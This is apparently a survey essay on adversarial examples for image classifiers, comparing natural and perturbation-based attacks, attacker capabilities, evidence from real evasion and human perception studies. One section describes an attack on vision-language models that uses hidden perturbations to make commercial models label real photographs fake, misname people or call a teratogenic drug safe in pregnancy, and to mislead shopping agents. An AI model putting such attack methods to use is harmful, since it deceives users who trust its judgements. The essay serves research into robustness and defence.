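Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) point out in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that slight rotations and shifts often change the input substantially, even though people may not find them meaningful. If someone rotates an image file to cause an error, the result is not a natural adversarial example, because the file was modified, and it is not a norm-bounded perturbation, because the change falls outside the norm ball. An unmodified photograph of a school bus lying on its side is a natural adversarial example if it causes an error, even though it may look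 much like the rotated image.

Goodfellow's picture of an apple in a mesh bag is a real photograph of real objects, staged to fool a model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider their images similar in spirit to those of an imagined "adversarial photographer", who can choose the viewpoint freely. Basart suggests that such a photographer's pictures could count as natural adversarial examples. This seems right as long as the objects are ordinary, because choosing an angle is a way of selecting among the possible pictures of a scene.

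A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it can be real and unmodified, but the object in it may not be ordinary. Song, Shu and colleagues describe an attacker who puts stickers on an existing stop sign, and another who manufactures a new sign to fool the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues separate their images from attacks with synthesised objects, which excludes a sticker whose pattern someone computed to fool a model but would allow an advertising sticker that happens to cause the same error. Nobody could tell which kind of sticker a photograph shows without knowing where the sticker came from.

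### Images generated to look natural

Zhao and colleagues used the term "natural adversarial examples" two years before ImageNet-A, for synthetic pictures. They objected that a classifier is unlikely to meet pixel perturbations in use, and wanted changes that mean something to people. They trained a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, and an inverter I, which estimates the list for a given picture x. Their adversarial example is

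x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

This method adapts the smallest-perturbation attack to another space. It still measures distance from a starting point, but between lists of numbers that describe pictures, so a small step might thicken a pen stroke. The search samples lists at random within a growing range around the starting point, I(x), and uses only the classifier's outputs.

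The formula requires the classifier's prediction to change but does not require the correct label to stay the same. In the experiment with churches and towers, some of the changes that turned "church" into "tower" sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower. A classifier that then predicts "tower" may be correct. When an image is allowed to change visibly, its original label cannot be assumed to apply to the new version.

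Song, Shu and colleagues therefore paid people to check the labels. Their method searches a generator's inputs, without starting from a photograph, for a picture that the attacked classifier assigns to a chosen wrong category while a separate classifier still assigns it to the intended one. Five online workers then labelled each picture, and the majority label counted as the true one. The attacks succeeded more than 84% of the time on digits, house numbers and faces, including against classifiers trained to resist perturbations.

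More recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. ACA (2023) and DiffAttack alter an existing photograph. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the internal code for the category's name until the generator produces an image that the classifier mislabels. AdvDiff (2024) adds the classifier's gradient to each generation step.

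Collins and colleagues found a problem with using the gradient in this way. The picture can be nearly identical to the one the generator would have made without the gradient, differing only by an ordinary small perturbation. It looks natural and has no real original, but it fools the classifier in the same way as the panda. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) produces such pictures on purpose by training a diffusion model on perturbed images to generate new ones.

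Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to get closer to real errors. It steers the generator towards a mixture of the true and the wrong category, for example with a prompt that names both a burger and a banana. It also averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the signal from tiny perturbations. To test the resemblance, they measured the FID between their pictures and ImageNet-A, where a lower score means the two sets are more alike. The scores below are for attacks on ResNet-50 and can't be compared with the 50.40 above, because FID also depends on how many images are compared.

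| Images | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Unattacked photographs | 94.7 |
| AdvDiff's method, random wrong category | 92.4 |
| ACA | 77.9 |
| DiffAttack | 76.8 |
| NatADiff, random wrong category | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong category | 95.9 |

NatADiff's images resemble real errors only partially at best. When the target is a random wrong category, they are much closer to ImageNet-A than AdvDiff's images, but no closer than DiffAttack's. When the target is a similar wrong category, they are slightly further from ImageNet-A than unattacked photographs are. Collins and colleagues attribute the good scores of ACA and DiffAttack to the photographs these methods start from, but those are the same unattacked photographs, which score 94.7.

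Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search among written instructions instead. A language model that can also read images proposes one edit to a photograph's background, one to the weather and one to the object's material or colour. An image editor makes the edits, and the attacked classifier returns its scores for the edited images. The language model refines the most damaging edit in the next round, and the method also tries combinations of edits. With at most 100 queries per photograph, it fooled eight classifiers between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time. The same language model checks whether each result looks plausible and still shows the original object, so the success rates are less certain than those of Song, Shu and colleagues, who had people check the labels.

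All these methods compute pictures against a model, in unlimited numbers, as perturbation attacks do. They have no pixel budget, so someone must confirm what each picture shows, as with natural adversarial examples. But "natural" describes how a generated picture looks, whereas for the dragonfly it describes where the picture came from. A classifier may fail on a generated picture because of traces left by the generator, which no camera would record.

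## Who can produce each kind of example

Anyone with a camera can take a photograph that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker who uses a perturbation needs software, a model to compute it against, and control over the file the classifier receives. Whether either kind threatens a real system also depends on the attacker's goal and who else will see the picture. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by such constraints into five action spaces and looked for a realistic scenario for each.

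### Five action spaces

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a real input | Getting past face recognition while guards watch |
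| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate wants to show a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, while a program looks for copies by comparing streams with the original. The fight has to remain watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with tricks that pirates already use, such as odd cropping or recording a television screen.

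In the face recognition scenario, the attackers are a group of people banned from a site who want to get any one of them inside. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. The attackers can use any disguise that passes for an ordinary face, because the guards don't compare it with the wearer's real face. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

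Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling scenario that required an indistinguishable perturbation. Being subtle often helps attackers deny what they did or go undetected for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from another picture.

Norm-bounded perturbations fit this empty category best, but still poorly. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but usually takes it far outside the norm ball. Two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other. A natural adversarial example can serve as a non-suspicious input because it is a real photograph. It can also serve as a content-constrained input if, for example, the attacker needs a picture of a dragonfly and any dragonfly will do. An attacker who has to work from a given image can use a natural adversarial example only if the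 model already gets that image wrong.

A defense that works in one action space may fail in another. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many max-norm attacks, and changed only the background of each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, producing an error after a median of six queries with no knowledge of the model. These pictures are content-preserving perturbations. They lie far outside the norm ball, and they aren't natural adversarial examples because someone modified them.

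### What each kind requires

| | Norm-bounded perturbation | Natural adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Gradients of the target or a substitute, or many queries | Predictions of the target or a substitute |
| Control of the input | Pixel values must arrive nearly unchanged | A camera or a collection of photographs |
| Labels | Copied from the starting point | A person has to check each picture |
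| Skill | Running attack software | Recognising the object |
| Main cost | Computing time | Patience |
| Occurs without an attacker | Hardly ever | Yes |

Someone who uploads a file controls its exact pixel values, at least until the website resizes or compresses it, but someone standing in front of a security camera does not. In a talk on attacking road sign recognition, Hammel said that small perturbations need a "bit-perfect input" and white-box access to the model to work. Camera noise, lighting and the angle of the object can undo the attack. In Hammel's demonstration, a smartphone photo of the altered image no longer fooled the model.

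Both conditions have exceptions. Basart notes that perturbed pictures can still fool a classifier after being carefully printed if the perturbation is large enough to see. An attacker without access to the model can compute the perturbation on a substitute model.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and its results partly show how often outsiders have the access they need. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and access the model itself, as white-box attacks require. Without the requirement of model access, the share rose to 34.6%. The survey covered many kinds of AI besides image classifiers, and about a quarter of the respondents left some questions unanswered.

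Query limits also rule out many black-box attacks. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the eleven published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared.

A search through unmodified photographs can succeed with fewer queries than a perturbation attack. If a model gets 1% of pictures wrong, 99 queries give a 63% chance of finding at least one error. This advantage disappears when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Some systems accept inputs from outsiders but never show them the result. Against these systems, both kinds of attacker have to prepare the example on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

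Few figures exist for how much attacks cost. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's working time. A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector suggests that this time matters. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

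Finding natural adversarial examples takes little technical training. In 2021 Google invited researchers, developers and enthusiasts to search 24 categories of its Open Images collection for pictures that models get wrong, according to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021). Such pictures also arise without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs, which many shops sell.

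Basart concludes that attackers can exploit a model's natural errors and don't need carefully computed perturbations. This is true for an attacker who will accept any error on any picture, but natural errors don't help someone who has to get a specific photograph past a filter or make the model mistake one person for another.

### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues use natural errors to challenge how perturbation research measures security. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits an unmodified picture, expecting the model to misclassify some such pictures.

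1. Under the usual rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture and may change it by up to ε. Changing nothing is within the rules.
2. The attacker succeeds if the model misclassifies the submitted picture.
3. An attacker who changes nothing therefore succeeds as often as the model errs on the clean test set, and every defence they surveyed has some test error.
4. Many defences against perturbations raise the test error.
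5. Those defences therefore make the test set attack easier.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to attackers who do not alter the picture. On RobustBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the leading defended model has 93.68% and 73.71%. The test set attack therefore succeeds on 5.2% of pictures against the ordinary model and 6.3% against the defended one. An attacker who can also perturb pictures by up to 8/255 succeeds on all of them against the ordinary model and on at least 26.3% against the defended one.

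The defended model's higher test error makes little difference to an attacker who can try many pictures. With 50 random pictures, the attacker has a 93% chance of finding at least one error in the ordinary model and a 96% chance in the defended one.

Gilmer and colleagues recommend assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure. This is sound advice when attackers can choose photographs but cannot control pixel values. When attackers can do both, a defence may be justified even if it slightly raises test error.

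Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in a subsection of the same paper. They had argued that a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger volume of the allowed inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that this volume is mostly irrelevant to security. He thought security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, so that an attack prepared on one model works on another.

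FGSM, the one-step attack behind the panda picture, produces a single altered picture for each starting picture and perturbation budget. These altered pictures occupy no volume in the space of all possible pictures, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

Natural adversarial examples are repeatable but harder to find on demand, because the searcher can only use the errors that turn up. Goodfellow's criteria therefore explain why perturbations deserve attention even if they make up a negligible part of all possible inputs, but the criteria don't show that any real attacker is confined to perturbations.

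### Hot dogs and stop signs

Users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, have carried out something like the test set attack for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled the app and made similar ones, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no machine learning expertise and didn't know how the model worked. All three pictures fit the definition of a natural adversarial example, although the dachshund's owner staged the scene, much as Goodfellow did with his apple in a mesh bag. People tend to post their successes, so we can't tell from the tweets how many attempts failed.

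Papers on perturbations often cite a scenario in which an attacker alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues object that this attacker has no need to be subtle, since anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may fail on the car's actual model, in different light or from another angle.

If someone knocks a stop sign face down, a classifier that detects no stop sign is correct, so improving the classifier would not solve the problem. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that car makers should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

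A subtle alteration to a sign might stay in place for months, whereas the authorities will soon notice and repair a fallen sign. This makes the subtle change more useful to an attacker who wants to cause repeated failures or avoid suspicion, but someone who only wants to cause a crash does not need to hide the change.

Other common examples fail for a similar reason. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person would then look at the photograph, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people as well. An intruder who has to pass a face recognition system and a human guard would likewise prefer a disguise that fools both.

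### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Goodfellow and several colleagues at Google Brain then designed a contest that didn't confine attackers to a norm ball, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The contest called for a model that could tell birds from bicycles and would never make a confident mistake. Attackers could submit any image that clearly showed one or the other, including perturbed pictures, rotated pictures and ordinary photographs. They would have full access to the model, including its weights.

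An attack counted only if all the human judges agreed on what the picture showed. The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident error would break the defence. To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstained, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the rest would go to successful attackers.

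Each team could make at most ten attacks a day because people had to judge every submission. Restricting attacks to a norm ball would have made this judging unnecessary.

The main contest seems never to have begun. The organisers planned to open it once defenders had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Two optimised pixel values, and the third shifted and rotated the image. An early baseline network from Google Brain scored 98.8% on the easiest of five tests and 2.5% on the hardest.

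The contest's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still lists the warm-up as under way. The project's entry in the Good First Issue software index, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last code change to September 2020. There appears to be no record of a prize being awarded. The contest therefore never tested whether a defence could hold out for 90 days against people free to choose their pictures.

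### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient-based attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

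This sample could easily miss a good perturbation attack, because the attack would make the detector confident in the wrong answer and the experts would never see the page. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The evidence for images is more direct. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic advertisements on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. They built a detector that examines the people in a picture separately from the rest, ran it on about 4 million images, and found 4,353 that advertisers had altered to get past automatic filters. The alterations were ordinary, plainly visible image edits, yet 35.6% of the pictures got past all four of the widely used filters the researchers tried.

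Yuan and colleagues also searched these pictures for nearly invisible perturbations and found none. To test their detector, they computed 200 pictures with such perturbations against one of the filters. The filter passed all 200, but the detector caught 196. Finding none in the advertisers' pictures is therefore good evidence that these advertisers weren't using such perturbations, although the study covers only two platforms in one country and its data are from 2018.

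The advertisers' pictures are content-preserving perturbations, like the pirated boxing match. They aren't natural adversarial examples, because they are modified, and the changes are much more visible than the barely visible ones that perturbation research studies. The advertisers also repeated whatever worked, as Goodfellow's criteria would predict. One picture appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users.

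Studies of other platforms describe similarly simple methods. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) examined 5,000 image messages from real users to learn how people evade moderation, and focused its tests on abusive text placed inside pictures. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2024) found that sellers used popular hashtags and code words and kept the sales message out of the main text. About 90% of their posts were still up after two months, but Twitter had banned almost 80% after six months.

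*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of "real-world" attacks, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. These cases show that the products were vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of what criminals do.

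More recent work has not overturned this conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders cannot see the model or query it. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it isn't independent evidence on that point. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best one instead of computing a gradient.

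*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested commercial image moderation with about 600,000 queries and reports that simple transformations, chosen without knowledge of the model, still break it. An attacker who can evade moderation with an ordinary edit has little reason to compute an imperceptible perturbation.

### When a hidden change is worth the trouble

All these attackers can make visible changes because the people who see the picture either want its content or don't care how it looks. Visible changes are a problem when the attacker needs a person to trust a picture that an AI system misreads. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for hidden perturbations on this basis. It studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. If someone asks such a model whether a news photograph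 is genuine, obvious alterations to the photograph would reveal the attack.

The attacker chooses a source image for the user to see and a target, either another image or a short text, for the model to perceive. Since the weights of commercial models are secret, the attacker works with several public models from the CLIP family, which turn pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The task is to

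maximise over x the sum over f of Sim(f(x), f(target)), subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε,

where each f is one of the public models and Sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues solved this with ordinary PGD, mostly with a budget of 8/255, and gave the resulting pictures to commercial models.

In one experiment, researchers perturbed eight photographs of well-known historical events towards the text "fake news". They then asked six models, five times each, whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of the trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

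In another experiment, they perturbed photographs of ten celebrities to make each one pass for each of the other nine. The four models that would name people failed to recognise the true person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%. Even with this method, causing any error was much easier than causing a specific one.

The attack could also mislead AI agents that shop or search on someone's behalf. A seller could perturb a product photograph so that a shopping assistant recommends the product. The seller would want the change to be hard to spot, so that they could deny tampering if an auditor later inspected the listing. An agent cannot reliably protect itself with a reverse image search. When Zhang and colleagues submitted a perturbed portrait of one public figure to Google's reverse image search, it returned results about another.

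These scenarios nearly fill the gap in Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, but they differ from the usual setup in perturbation research, where the attacker is given a random picture. Here the attacker chooses the source image, can try several versions privately and needs only one that works. The user usually never sees the original, so the picture only has to look unsuspicious. If the original is a famous photograph, the picture must also show the familiar scene, and an unrelated natural adversarial example would not.

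Some of the most alarming results also needed larger changes. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an acne medicine that can cause birth defects, and six of the seven models they tried then described the medicine as safe during pregnancy. They used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, because images with prominent text were harder to attack. An attentive user might notice a change of that size.

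These are researchers' demonstrations, like many of the cases in MITRE's collection, but an attacker would have a much clearer motive here than in the stop sign scenario. The software is public and the method is years old, so the lack of known attacks is not evidence that attacks would be difficult.

Hidden changes can also serve people who aren't criminals. Some artists alter their pictures to make their style harder for image generators to imitate, and they have a strong reason to keep the changes faint, since visible distortion would spoil the work for people. But they usually target models that will train on the pictures, whereas the attacks on classifiers discussed here begin after training has ended.

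## What people can see

Researchers often call perturbations "imperceptible", which can mean that nobody can tell the changed picture from its original, that the picture doesn't look suspicious on its own, or that people can still see plainly what it shows. By definition, people can see plainly what a natural adversarial example shows, and it usually looks ordinary, but there is no original to compare it with.

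### Two guards

Suppose a classifier sorts incoming photographs and a guard looks at each one first. At one entrance, the guard has the original of every expected photograph and rejects any picture that looks different from its original. At another, the guard has no originals and rejects any picture that looks tampered with or out of place. The classifier's owner can also ask either guard what a picture shows.

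A picture that nobody can distinguish from a clear and ordinary original is itself clear and ordinary, so it gets past both guards. But a picture can look ordinary without matching the expected original.

| Submitted picture | Guard with the original | Guard without the original | Is the true content plain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph perturbed by 2/255 | Rarely notices | Has little reason to object | Yes |
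| Photograph perturbed by 8/255 | Often notices | May take the change for noise or compression | Usually |
| Photograph shifted by one pixel | Rarely notices | Has no reason to object | Yes |
| Digit with a line drawn across it | Notices at once | Probably objects | Yes |
| Natural adversarial example in place of the expected photograph | Notices at once | Usually has no reason to object | Yes |
| Natural adversarial example where any photograph is allowed | Has nothing to compare it with | Usually has no reason to object | Yes |

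"Usually" is needed for natural adversarial examples because an unaltered photograph can still look odd, like the dachshund in a hot dog costume.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) makes a similar distinction between two threat models. Its perceptual threat model allows any change to a photograph that people can't notice, which is the rule the guard with the original enforces. The unrestricted threat model allows any picture that the classifier labels differently from people, so it includes natural adversarial examples. Neither matches the rule of the guard without the original, who lets through a visibly different picture as long as it looks ordinary.

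### Distance and appearance

A norm is a poor measure of what either guard would notice. If the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel picture is black and the right half is white, few people would see the edge move by one pixel, but the move changes 672 colour values by the full 255 steps. The max norm of that change is 255 and its ℓ2 norm is 255 × √672 ≈ 6,610. Changing every colour value in the picture by 8 steps gives a smaller ℓ2 norm, 8 × √150,528 ≈ 3,104. Shifting a photograph full of fine texture by one pixel also changes nearly every colour value, so the ℓ0 norm is large too.

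In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Jordan, Manoj and colleagues conclude that faint noise accounts for only some of the changes people would overlook. They built attacks that combine noise with small shifts, rotations and local displacements of pixels. Networks they trained against only noise or only geometric changes remained vulnerable to the other kind.

An obvious change can have a smaller norm than an invisible one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a tennis ball with two altered versions. One looks the same as the original and is at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3 from it. In the other, the tennis ball is gone and the main object is a strawberry, yet the distance is only 23.2. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial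 Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19 and shows random noise of the same size for comparison.

This happens because the ℓ2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of where they are in the image. At a distance of 19, the squared changes sum to 361. If they are spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each value changes by about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 12 steps out of 255. The same distance also allows a change of 0.3 to every value in a patch about 37 pixels square, which is enough to paint over a small object.

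### How often people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible attacks were to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another picture for a second, then said whether the two were the same or different. One picture was a photograph from a set of 100 ImageNet categories, and the other was either an attacked version of it or an identical copy. Workers called 4.1% of the identical pairs different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

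The table gives the share of attacked pairs that workers called different. The norms are in steps of the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm of 2, 4 or 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 norm of 600, 1,200 or 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Slight displacement of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

The ℓ2 bounds come to about 1.5, 3 and 6 steps per colour value when spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input. Workers also answered "different" for some identical pairs. If they did so equally often when they missed a change, they noticed the max-norm changes in about 3%, 7% and 36% of cases. Changes at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 were therefore nearly invisible under these conditions, but those at 8/255 were not.

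The conditions favoured the attacker because the workers had to remember the first picture while a blank screen was shown, whereas someone with the original could compare the two side by side for as long as necessary, or have a program subtract one file from the other. Laidlaw and colleagues computed each attack against a classifier trained to resist that type of attack. Perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier may look different, so the percentages may not apply to them.

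A guard who can't see the original picture has a harder task, and it is difficult to test fairly. In the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants judged whether single pictures were perturbed. But each of the ten photographs appeared in five versions, one clean and four with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, so participants could compare them from memory. Participants also received instructions on what to look for, with examples. A guard has neither advantage and would probably notice less.

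Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a better measure than a norm and used LPIPS, which feeds both pictures to a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal signals are. Across the attacks they tested, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of workers who noticed a change. The ℓ2 distance did worse than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. The correlation uses averages for whole types of attack, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a single picture.

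They then trained a classifier against attacks bounded by LPIPS. On the 100 categories, it withstood all five of their other attack types on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for max-norm training and 12.3% for ℓ2 training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, while an ordinary network reached 89.1%. Their strongest LPIPS attack still cut the new classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. Workers noticed that attack, which the paper describes as imperceptible, in 27% of pairs at the bound used in this test.

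No simple formula is likely to close the gap completely. Tramèr and colleagues consider an ideal distance, under which every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification problem.

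### When a small change alters the true class

The goldfinch and pineapple pictures point to a flaw in the goal of norm-bounded robustness. A model that is robust within a ball assigns the same class to every picture in it. If the ball around the goldfinch picture includes the pineapple picture, the model must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a picture whose true class has changed without changing the model's prediction.

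Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives picture x a different true class. Some harmless changes, such as a shift, may be larger than ε*(x), in which case any budget the defender chooses leaves room for one of two errors. If the budget is below ε*(x), the model may still fail on those harmless changes. If it is above ε*(x), the allowed changes include one that alters the true class, and a fully robust model must get the resulting picture wrong.

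Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier of handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black or white. This removes almost any change smaller than half the brightness range. An attacker can add grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, but the rounding erases them and the classifier still labels the image "1".

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within a perturbation budget to see whether people would label them differently. For each digit, an automatic method found a training digit of another class that looked similar after a small rotation or shift, then changed the original to resemble it as closely as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on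 a new label. With a max-norm budget of 0.4 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88%.

One of the networks was proven to keep the right answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and 12% of the hand-altered ones. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct after any change of that size.

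Robust training seems to make these errors more common. On digits whose label had changed under a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and the network of Mądry and colleagues never did. That comparison used a few dozen digits at most, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network also scored 0%. In a more convincing later experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

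A budget of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usual on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the problem isn't yet apparent on ImageNet, where no model resists changes large enough to replace an object. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has since reported evidence of it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the team's own model, the leader on RobustBench. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 pictures failed this test. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

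If people classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These figures are weakly supported because they rely on three raters from the team that built the model. The raters also got more than a tenth of the unattacked versions wrong, so some of the 727 were probably unclear before the attack. But every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, so some of the errors the leaderboard counts against the model are due to changes in the pictures.

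Robust models don't always divide pictures into categories as people do, even though people and the robust model often made the same mistake. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator, each optimised so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would disagree about it, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two categories. Each classifier matched their individual choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

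The first result follows largely from the design. When two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the person, so the average has to be about 50%. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so robustness within a norm ball evidently doesn't make a model classify pictures the way people do.

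### Whether perturbations sway people

Bartoldson's pictures fooled people partly because the attack had to fool a robust model. Perturbations computed against ordinary models have a much weaker effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that perturbations that fool many different models also influence people who see the picture only briefly.

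Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people first with brief displays and later without a time limit. In the brief-display test, which used a large budget of 32 steps, 38 people chose between the true category and the one the attack aimed for, such as "dog" and "cat". As a control, they also saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size but breaks its alignment with the picture. The aligned perturbation raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The perturbation may have caused the extra errors simply by hiding useful details.

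The next experiments used budgets from 2 to 16 steps, with about 390 people in each. Participants looked at two nearly identical versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. When the picture showed something else, they chose the version perturbed towards "cat" about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the budget.

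This shows that people's visual systems respond to some of the same patterns as the networks. The question forced people to make a choice that the picture's main content didn't help with, so a very faint signal could influence their choice. The result doesn't mean that one person in twenty mistook the picture for a cat. A guard who has to name the object can rely on the main content.

Psychologists have also studied synthetic pictures that networks label confidently, including some that look like television static. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can often anticipate the label a machine will give. This does not mean that they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement between people and machines was weak and fell to near chance under tighter controls. Participants seemed to be guessing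 from superficial features such as colour and from the short list of possible answers.

### People's accuracy on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that the graduate students who had built ImageNet-A were about 90% accurate on its images. This estimate is the only evidence that people can recognise what the images show.

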